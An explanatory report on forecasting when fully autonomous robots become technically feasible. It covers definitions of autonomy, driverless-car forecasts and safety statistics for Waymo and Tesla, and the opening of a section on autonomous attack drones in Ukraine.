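# Forecasting when fully autonomous military and civilian robots become technically feasible

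## What full autonomy and technical feasibility mean

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) defines a robot, roughly, as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. This definition includes driverless cars, drones, warehouse arms and humanoids. Many of these machines still depend on people, such as a pilot who steers a drone or a technician who frees a jammed gripper. Engineers, investors, generals and lawmakers have all tried to forecast when robots will no longer need that help. The timing matters particularly to lawmakers, because a rule about robots can take years to write.

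A robot is *fully autonomous* if it completes its whole task, within stated conditions, with no person controlling, approving or rescuing it. A task is *technically feasible* once a machine can do it at a stated level of reliability, whether or not the machine is legal, affordable or in use. A forecast cannot be judged right or wrong unless it states the task, the conditions, the reliability and the permitted human help.

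### Autonomy belongs to functions

A robot must move, find its way, recognise what is around it, choose what to act on, and recover from faults, and it can be autonomous in some of these tasks but not others. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) therefore treated autonomy as a property of functions and judged the label "imprecise, if not meaningless" when applied to a whole system. They catalogued 381 military systems. Of the 336 that could move, 277 had some autonomy in movement. Targeting came next, with 154 systems automating at least one step of it, while only 56 did so for gathering and interpreting intelligence and 55 for working alongside other machines or troops.

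The MQ-4C Triton, a large American surveillance drone in the catalogue, is autonomous in some functions but not in others. It can plan its own route, but a person sets the speed, altitude and objective. Its software can detect and classify targets from camera and radar data, and the drone can mark them for a strike, but it carries no weapon.

A robot can also have a function without performing it well. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target-recognition software in 2017 compared sensor readings with stored signatures of large objects such as tanks, and that its false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Robotic sentry guns could detect that a shape was human but could not tell a soldier from a civilian.

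Whether a robot can operate autonomously depends on its surroundings as much as on the machine itself. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) explains why drones could navigate autonomously before cars could. A drone's internal model of the world can be little more than a map of preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, which radar updates in flight. A car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and predict where each will be a few seconds later. A system's *operating conditions* are the places, weather, tasks and other limits within which it is designed to work.

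### The person's remaining part

Under *remote control*, a person at a distance steers the robot's movements. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines terms for driverless cars, calls this remote driving and does not count it as driving automation. The distance hardly matters, since someone standing next to a self-parking car and holding down a button on the key fob, ready to release it if a dog runs out, is also a remote driver.

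*Remote assistance* is harder to classify. The robot acts by itself throughout, but a remote person gives it information or advice when it meets something it can't handle. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a car stops at unannounced roadworks and a remote worker gives it a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the worker looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to drive on. The car does all the steering and braking in both cases, so SAE's standard still counts the trip as driverless. But the trip would have ended there without help, so it would not meet a strict definition of full autonomy.

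The usual distinction for weapons is between human approval and human supervision. Under *human approval*, the machine may find and track a target, but a person must consent before it fires. This is called having a human "in the loop". Under *human supervision*, the machine fires unless a person stops it, and the human is "on the loop". If nobody is in a position to stop the weapon, the human is "out of the loop". Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 50 systems that used target recognition only to advise an operator and 49 that could engage targets without the operator's direct involvement. Public sources were unclear about another 31.

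The term "supervision" is particularly confusing because the civilian and military fields use it to classify systems in opposite ways. For SAE International, supervising is what a driver does while a lower-level assistance feature is switched on, so a car that needs supervision is still being driven by a human. The Pentagon treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a gun watched by an attentive person with a stop button counts as autonomous, though a car watched in the same way does not. Anyone who compares forecasts across the two fields has to correct for this difference.

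The *intervention rate*, which is how often a person must step in per mile, task or hour, is a more useful measure of autonomy than a category. It can fall gradually, so "no person needed" is in practice a threshold that somebody has to choose.

### Levels for cars and a threshold for weapons

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Forecasts of driverless cars concern the top three.

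At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over promptly when alerted. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures. If a computing module or the main power supply fails, it switches to a backup and brings the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. A Level 4 system works only within certain operating conditions, which the standard calls its "operational design domain", and Level 5 removes that restriction. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a Level 4 car with no controls for a human driver can't take passengers to every destination, as a Level 5 car can.

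The SAE levels describe individual features rather than whole vehicles, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature in town and a Level 3 feature on the motorway. Level 4 also doesn't specify how broad the operating conditions must be. One of SAE International's own examples is a driverless vehicle confined to a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A taxi that covers a whole city at night would also be Level 4. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it includes the operating conditions. The standard also advises against the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving", but almost nobody outside the committee has followed that advice.

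Weapons have no such ladder and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The most widely quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Campaigners and journalists usually mean much the same by a *fully autonomous weapon*. Both definitions depend on the operator's role rather than the machine's intelligence.

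A weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on who selects its targets. Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to a ship selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a drone sent to hunt for any tank of that model would be autonomous.

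### Readiness levels and four dates

Engineers have a general scale for the maturity of a technology, which NASA devised for spacecraft and which defence ministries and research funders later took over. It has nine *technology readiness levels*, or TRLs:

1. Researchers observe the basic principles.
2. They formulate a concept and a use for it.
3. Experiments show that the critical function works.
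4. Components work together in a laboratory.
5. Components work in a realistic environment.
6. A prototype works in a realistic environment.
7. A prototype works in the actual operating environment.
8. The finished system passes its qualification tests.
9. The finished system proves itself in real operations.

The scale is good at distinguishing a laboratory result from a product. For robots, however, every level from 5 up refers to an environment that the user must specify. The same delivery robot may be at level 9 on a closed campus and at level 5 on icy city pavements. The scale also omits price. Forecasts of autonomy therefore tend to confuse four dates that can be many years apart.

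The earliest is usually the *first demonstration*, when a robot does the task at least once without help, at around TRL 6 or 7. Demonstrations make news but are weak evidence of further progress. The US Navy's X-47, an experimental autonomous combat aircraft, completed many successful sea trials, but Chatham House reports that the Navy then planned to use it as a refuelling tanker. Under the Pentagon's directive, "fielding" a weapon means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

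*Dependable work within limited conditions* comes next, and establishing it takes far more evidence than a demonstration provides. If a robot completes *n* tasks without a failure, and the tasks are independent and typical of the work, then with 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. One flawless run is therefore almost no evidence of a low failure rate. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a failure. Long tasks are harder because errors compound. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step job only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To finish 98 per cent of the time, it must get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time.

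*Dependable work in almost any conditions* is the date most people have in mind when they hear "fully autonomous". It demands the same reliability across weather, places and situations that the designers did not list in advance. Humanoid robots show the distance. According to Stanford University, some are ready for inspection and simple assembly in structured industrial settings, and they are approaching the dexterity needed to work near trained staff. Eldercare, hospitality and housework, where the robot meets the general public, still pose major technical problems. (Stanford adapted its chart of these stages from Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, so the near end of it may be on the hopeful side.)

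*Affordable wide use* depends on cost, law and demand as well as engineering, and is not part of technical feasibility. Stanford University gives average humanoid prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 and treats cost as one of the main reasons households have not bought them. Affordable wide use need not come last. Robot vacuum cleaners sold in large numbers even though they never became dependable in nearly all conditions, because they only needed to work on flat floors.

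### Three machines and a moving date

Once an operator switches it to automatic mode, a fixed air-defence gun that guards a base against incoming rockets detects, selects and fires at targets by itself, because the rockets arrive too fast for a person to respond. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, which exempts this type from its special senior review. But a person watches the gun and can stop it, so it doesn't meet any definition that reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop. It falls even further short of the British defence ministry's 2017 definition, which requires a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent", because it only matches fast objects against criteria that people stored in it.

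A robot vacuum cleaner passes the everyday test of autonomy because it uses sensors and a program to do its intended task without human intervention. It fails the strict test of full autonomy if its owner has to untangle it from a cable. Boulanin and Verbruggen use it as an example of a simple control system, with fixed rules and a map of the floor. Chatham House would call such a machine automated. It reserves "autonomous" for systems that reason with probabilities and may respond differently to the same input, which excludes many machines that work all day without human help.

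A driverless taxi such as Waymo's carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so in ordinary speech it is fully autonomous. On SAE International's scale it is Level 4 rather than Level 5, because it works only in certain places. On trips when a remote worker has to help it past an obstacle, it does not meet a definition of full autonomy that rules out human help.

Changing the definition can move the forecast date by decades. When SAE International revised its driving automation levels in 2021, The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that no company had achieved Level 5 and that many in the industry thought it might be decades away. By then, driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in a suburb of Phoenix.

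The spread is wider for weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, use a stricter definition. Their machine must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it, and they conclude that nobody has fielded one. A few pages later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements may be defensible, but only under different definitions. The choice of definition alone can move the date of the first fully autonomous weapon by more than thirty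 years.

The definitions are also changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, with a review every year after that. Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, as well as the munitions themselves. The International Organization for Standardization lists its version of the driving standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. A forecast based on one of these documents should name the edition.

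### Whether full autonomy is the right target

Some experts think the question is badly posed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money. It reasoned, in a passage Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, that every autonomous system is a joint system of people and machines, "supervised by humans to some degree", and that there are no fully autonomous weapons, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued similarly in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). Drawing on undersea, aerial and space robots, he held that automation moves human decisions to other people and earlier moments, from the pilot to the programmer, and seldom removes them. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to drop "full" autonomy and ask how autonomy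 changes human control.

The objection is largely right. People choose the gun's location, the taxi's service area and the drone's list of targets. A forecast of robots with no human influence would describe something nobody is trying to build. The objection also seriously weakens predictions of "full autonomy by 2035" that don't specify a task.

The objection is weaker against a definition that already includes stated conditions, since somebody has to state them. A sailor under orders still decides when to fire, and a log can record whether a person or a program made that decision. Moving the decision to a program also has large consequences. Bondar and Mande report that a typical strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people, and that most such drones are lost when jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone that needs no approval after launch avoids both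 limits. It is worth forecasting when such drones will become dependable, even though a commander still chooses the battlefield.

We cannot tell from the log whether the machine could have managed alone. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out its whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator makes the final decision on each target. Such rules often reflect remaining technical weaknesses, and sometimes just caution. Neither an operator's involvement nor a manufacturer's brochure is therefore good evidence of whether full autonomy is feasible. Finding out requires testing the machine without an operator, in the stated conditions, often enough to measure how it fails.

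## Driverless cars: the forecasts and what happened

Driverless cars have the longest record of dated public forecasts of any civilian robot, and enough of the dates have passed to check the forecasts. By September 2012, Google's dozen test cars had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles in California, without an accident according to the company. *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reports that the governor rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Prius that month to sign a law on such cars. After this first demonstration, people began to forecast how long it would take for the cars to work dependably.

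### Six forecasts and their results

1. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). This was too early. Five years ran out in 2017, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in a suburb of Phoenix by 2021. Brin also predicted that day that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. That forecast came true, though only for taxis in a few places.

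2. In October 2015 a reporter asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, when people might be able to buy such a car. He indicated four years and said of his 12-year-old son, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." This was wrong, since nobody could buy one in 2019. According to Fortune (2015), most car executives expected a wait of a decade or more, which was a much better guess.

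3. In August 2016 Ford (2016) announced plans for a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle", which was to start work as a taxi or shared car in 2021. This was wrong. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen withdrew from Argo AI, the company they had backed to develop the technology, and it shut down. Ford's chief executive said then that "Profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off", as Fortune (2022) reported.

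4. In June 2016 Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* that cars able to drive in every situation "will not be here until 2075". He expected Level 4 cars "within the next decade". He was right about Level 4, and Level 5 is still open. But he expected the most widespread version to be private cars on mapped stretches of freeway in fair weather. It turned out to be taxis on city streets.

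5. In January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave "NET 2032" (no earlier than 2032) for a driverless taxi service in a major American city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. In Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concedes that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years earlier than that. He adds that it isn't quite what he meant, because remote workers help the cars.

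6. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that "next year for sure" Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis" in use, as quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. This was wrong by a very wide margin. Tesla had none in 2020. It began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each.

All four forecasters who were building the cars gave at least one date that was too early. Six hand-picked forecasts can't establish a pattern, but in 2017 Brooks assembled a larger sample of twenty predictions by industry executives. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and he scores all eighteen as misses. He chose the predictions himself and scores them strictly. He doesn't count a taxi that sometimes gets remote help as driverless, although SAE International does. Ford's and Musk's forecasts were wrong under either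 definition.

Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars moved back about as fast as time passed, so they gave almost no information about when the technology would arrive. In September 2013 he expected cars to drive themselves for 90 per cent of miles within three years. He put full self-driving three years away in June 2015, two years away in December 2015, and about two years away in April 2017. In November 2018 he expected it the next year.

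In the 2019 presentation, Musk distinguished a car that has every necessary feature, a car whose occupants need not pay attention, and a car reliable enough to convince a regulator. He predicted the first for the end of 2019, the second for mid-2020 and the third for the end of 2020. The order was sensible, but his error seems to have been allowing only about six months for each step. Going from a car that can do everything to one that does it dependably has taken the industry most of a decade.

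Sceptics have also been wrong or misquoted. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", but Tesla put it into service that autumn. Shladover used to say that Level 5 would not become feasible until *after* 2040, but people began quoting him as saying it would arrive *in* 2040, so he moved the date to 2075. Other "not before" forecasts are likely to be misquoted in the same way.

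### What the early demonstrations left out

Google's 300,000 miles without a crash were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock put the reported crash rate of American drivers at 190 per 100 million miles, or about 0.6 crashes in 300,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a crash. Developers also almost always tested with trained operators behind the wheel, ready to take over, so the record depended on the operators as well as the cars.

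Much of the missing capability concerned rare situations. Shladover's article in Scientific American lists left turns across traffic, snow, ice, traffic police, crossing guards and emergency vehicles. City drivers encounter some of these every day, but others occur once in thousands of trips and are of many kinds, so a test fleet can drive for a long time without encountering most of them.

The cars also had to predict what other people would do, including how they would react to the car. Brooks describes a delivery driver unloading a nine-foot pallet from a truck on Brooks's steep San Francisco street in November 2025, when an empty Waymo came downhill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He argues that a human driver would have realised the truck was never going to reverse down the hill, and would have turned round. The Waymo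 eventually turned round, probably because a remote worker told it where to go.

Driverless cars needed perception systems that missed almost no real hazards and also raised very few false alarms, because braking hard for a paper bag on a busy road is itself dangerous. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires better sensors or better algorithms.

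Developers then had to prove that their cars were safe. Shladover calculated that human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once in 3.3 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once in 64,000 hours. He thought matching this record would take new mathematical methods for proving software correct. Verifying and validating software, he noted, already accounts for half the cost of a new aircraft. Ford said in 2022, according to The Robot Report, that it was still waiting for cheap and reliable sensors, algorithms that could run on a car's limited computing power, and neural networks that drive more safely than a person in complicated city traffic.

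### How developers narrowed the gaps

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is the fullest account of how one developer tackled these problems, though it is a company's explanation of its own success. Waymo's cars perceive their surroundings with lidar (laser ranging), which measures shape and distance, cameras, which read signs and traffic lights, and radar, which tracks speed and works through fog and heavy rain. A detailed stored map supplies the permanent features of the road, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is moving or new.

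For the early demonstrations of driverless cars, developers wrote a separate software module for each job, such as spotting pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo replaced these modules with a few large neural networks trained on much more data. Nobody can fully inspect how such a network reaches a decision, so a separate onboard system checks each path the networks propose against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the ones that fail.

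Simulation is the main tool for rare situations. Replaying a recording of a near-miss is of limited use because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the software under test does. In a *closed-loop* simulation, the other cars react, so if the simulated Waymo brakes, the car behind it brakes or swerves. Engineers can use this to prepare the software for events that a real car might meet once in millions of miles. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles, and another AI system searches the simulated and real driving for bad behaviour, which engineers then investigate.

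It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed. Tesla has tried to do without two of them. Musk called lidar a "fool's errand" in 2019, and the company set out to rely on cameras and neural networks. Waymo's results are much better so far, but it also started earlier and expanded more slowly, so comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

Developers also narrowed the gaps by choosing an easier task. In 2012 most people imagined a family car that would take its owner anywhere. Such a car has to be affordable, which Shladover thought would rule out the redundant equipment that airliners carry. A taxi earns fares all day, so it can justify more expensive sensors. Its operator can also choose the streets, withdraw the fleet in bad weather, and keep staff on hand to help. A forecast based only on software improvement would have missed this change of task, which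 is a large part of why Level 4 arrived while the car Urmson described did not.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Suppose that a car has a probability *r* of a fatal event in any one mile, and that miles are independent. The probability of driving *n* miles with no fatal event is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate *r* would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

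e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

The previous section took its "3/*n*" rule from Kalra and Paddock, who applied it to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109, the rate per mile, gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

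That is the minimum, for a test with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million, because the tester must rule out that a car more dangerous than a human driver had so few deaths by chance. To estimate the car's death rate to within 20 per cent, the tester has to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

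Driverless Future points out that one crash can kill several people, so a tester should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, which raises the minimum from 275 million to 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND report and similar studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten crashes. That criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which doesn't rely on the normal distribution.

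Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and that regulators would need rules that could change as evidence came in. They were right about testing before release. Companies began carrying passengers long before they had driven enough miles to demonstrate safety, and collected that evidence while operating the service.

Showing that driverless cars cause fewer injuries takes far less driving than showing that they cause fewer deaths. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a lower rate. This is why the evidence on injuries is now strong while the evidence on deaths is still limited.

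### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its total was about 271 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to company figures relayed in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the gap was even wider for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

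Those two numbers imply about 1,025 expected injury crashes and about 185 actual ones. With 185 crashes, chance alone would move the reduction by only about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is in the human baseline, which Waymo has to estimate for the same kinds of roads and which depends on how many minor crashes people don't report.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage varied by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception. A low average crash rate across several cities is therefore a poor basis for forecasting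 the rate in the next one.

The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. With no deaths, Waymo would be almost exactly at the 275-million-mile threshold. A single death would leave it well short, even if another driver caused the crash, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would pass the threshold for one death in the spring of 2027, but would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

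Even those dates rest on generous assumptions. The national rate includes motorcycles and country roads, while Waymo drives passenger cars mostly in cities. If people die less often per mile in that kind of driving, the benchmark should be lower and the required mileage higher. The calculation also assumes that the same software drove all 271 million miles. Waymo keeps updating its software, so some of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use, and a bad update would reach the whole fleet at once.

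Crash statistics can also miss faults that matter to a regulator. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing, but the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because road crews work inside those closures.

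The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections hadn't held. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) noted that the company had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets. The ban lasts until the company shows that a correction works.

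Shladover had expected Level 4 to spread first on freeways, which have clear markings, no junctions and normally no pedestrians. Ordinary driving may well be easier there than in cities, but the rare situations may well be harder. When a line of cones closes a lane overnight, for example, cars meet it at high speed and next to people on foot, and a stored map won't show it until somebody updates it.

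Driverless-car software still needs repairs. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### How much the cars still depend on people

Brooks writes that Waymo and its rivals don't advertise how often their cars need advice from a remote worker, and that people believe they need it once every few miles. If so, a large share of trips would not be fully autonomous under a strict definition. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

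A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in relying on staff to help driverless cars. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city. Waymo paused the service and later changed the software so that the cars would act more decisively in a power cut.

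Average intervention rates don't show this kind of failure. If a fleet needs help once every hundred miles, its staff can easily handle requests spread evenly through the day, but not the same number in a single hour. A power cut, storm or earthquake can cause such a rush, and may also take down the phone network that staff use to help the vehicles. An assessment of whether a robot can do without people should therefore consider its performance on its worst day as well as its average.

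Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first driverless taxi company to run regularly in the centre of a major American city. It later admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

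### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla is several years behind. Its Austin taxis had at least seven reported accidents by October 2025, even with an employee in the front seat. By July 2026 the company had removed the employee from some cars and claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is vague, but even if it covered every crash, a clean record of that length would only show that the crash rate is below about eight per million miles, and eight is nearly twice the human rate in the insurers' study.

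That autumn Tesla launched a service with its purpose-built Cybercab. The cars crashed eight times in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The crashes were probably less serious than that number suggests. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 miles per hour, while both crashes that caused injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver aboard. Without the mileage, it is impossible to calculate a crash rate.

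The intervention record is just as incomplete. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five cases in federal crash reports in which remote operators had stepped in, and questioned whether the service was Level 4. The answer depends on whether those operators steered the cars or only gave advice. Crash reports also omit the interventions that didn't end in a crash, which are most of what a forecaster would want to know about.

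*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes deaths in privately owned Teslas whose owners were using driver assistance that a person must supervise. These crashes are evidence about people supervising machines, and only indirectly about machines driving alone.

### How far driving is a guide to other robots

Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles by 2012, and by 2021 the public could ride in them without a driver in one suburb. One of the world's best-funded developers therefore took about nine years to get from an impressive demonstration to a small service, and freeways were still a problem five years later. The nine-year figure does not apply directly to other robots, because several features of driving made it unusually slow to automate and others made it unusually easy.

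Driverless cars were slow to develop because their errors can kill. Halving the failure rate that a developer has to demonstrate doubles the testing required. Showing that a warehouse robot drops no more than one parcel in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a drop, which one robot could complete in 50 hours at one parcel a minute. A car has to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. The history of driverless cars is therefore too pessimistic a guide to robots whose mistakes do little harm, but a better guide to robots that lift patients, work beside children or carry weapons.

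Public roads made driverless cars harder to deploy in some ways and easier in others. A developer can't clear strangers off a street, and a regulator can shut down part of a service within days. A factory owner can put up a fence, train the staff and rearrange the floor to suit the machine, so a robot can be useful there much earlier. But roads have lanes, signs, traffic rules and accurate maps. Homes have none of these, so a kitchen is in some respects harder for a robot than a street.

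The strongest reason to think that driving understates the difficulty of general-purpose robots is that it involves almost no manipulation. Brooks counts steering, motor torque and braking as the three controls in a car, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints. A car also has to avoid touching anything except the road, whereas a robot that folds laundry or helps someone out of bed has to make contact all day and control the force. Data was also easier to get for cars. By 2016 Tesla was collecting data from more than 3 million miles of driving a day from its customers' cars, and no comparable stream of recordings exists for manual work.

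A driverless car in difficulty can usually stop. That can cause a traffic jam, as it has in San Francisco, but it rarely kills anyone. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, and a small drone falls to the ground.

Other road users also help a driverless car, because nearly all of them want to avoid a crash. They brake, wave and leave room. An enemy soldier would jam a military robot's signals, hide from its cameras and change methods whenever it learned to cope. A driverless car's safety record is therefore very weak evidence of how well a robot would perform against an enemy.

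## Attack drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether weapons can work without an operator against a determined enemy, but the data are much worse than for self-driving cars. No regulator publishes how many drones fly or how often they fail, and most public evidence comes from drone makers, soldiers and one side's investigators.

### Four forecasts

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (November 2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, cited a prediction by "some military and robotics experts" that such weapons could be developed "within 20 to 30 years", or between 2032 and 2042. The accompanying press release attributed the same range to "many experts" and added that some expected the weapons sooner. Both documents used the usual definition of fully autonomous weapons, but the report also included weapons whose human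 supervisors have too little control to matter.

In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed an open letter in which they called for a ban on autonomous weapons and put their deployment "years, not decades" away. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, reported that the British defence ministry thought fully autonomous weapons were probably already feasible for some uses in the air and at sea. His account is second-hand and concerns only whether engineers could build such weapons. He also described an American research programme for groups of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike when jamming had cut them off from their commander.

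People usually attribute the last forecast to Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024 and then became the country's ambassador in London. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), he predicted that by 2027 people would be "fully or partially removed" from decisions about which targets to attack.

Zaluzhnyi (2025), in *A technological war of attrition and how to win it*, a text from autumn 2024, only called this "possible" and gave no date. He mentioned a period of two years when predicting something else, that attack and defence would return to a balance in which armies could advance again. The year 2027 comes from an interview in November 2024, in which he said technology would prevent serious breakthroughs at the front until around then, as the Kyiv Independent's *Zaluzhnyi* reported. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's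 decisive moment* put the year next to the remark about targets and left out the word "possible", and later articles treated the combination as a deadline. Shladover's forecast for cars was misreported in much the same way.

Zaluzhnyi has stayed vague since. In February 2026 he said autonomous and semi-autonomous robots would fight future wars, according to Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’* (2026).

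### An attack as six functions

A drone attack involves at least six functions, and software has taken them over at very different speeds.

| Function | Automation by late 2026 | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the area | Common | Choose the destination |
| Detect objects | Common, with many misses | Watch the video as well |
| Classify them | Works best in open country | Confirm what the object is |
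| Select a target | Rare, and disputed | Decide what to attack |
| Strike it | Common | Lock the drone onto the target |
| Assess the result | Little public evidence | Send another drone to look |

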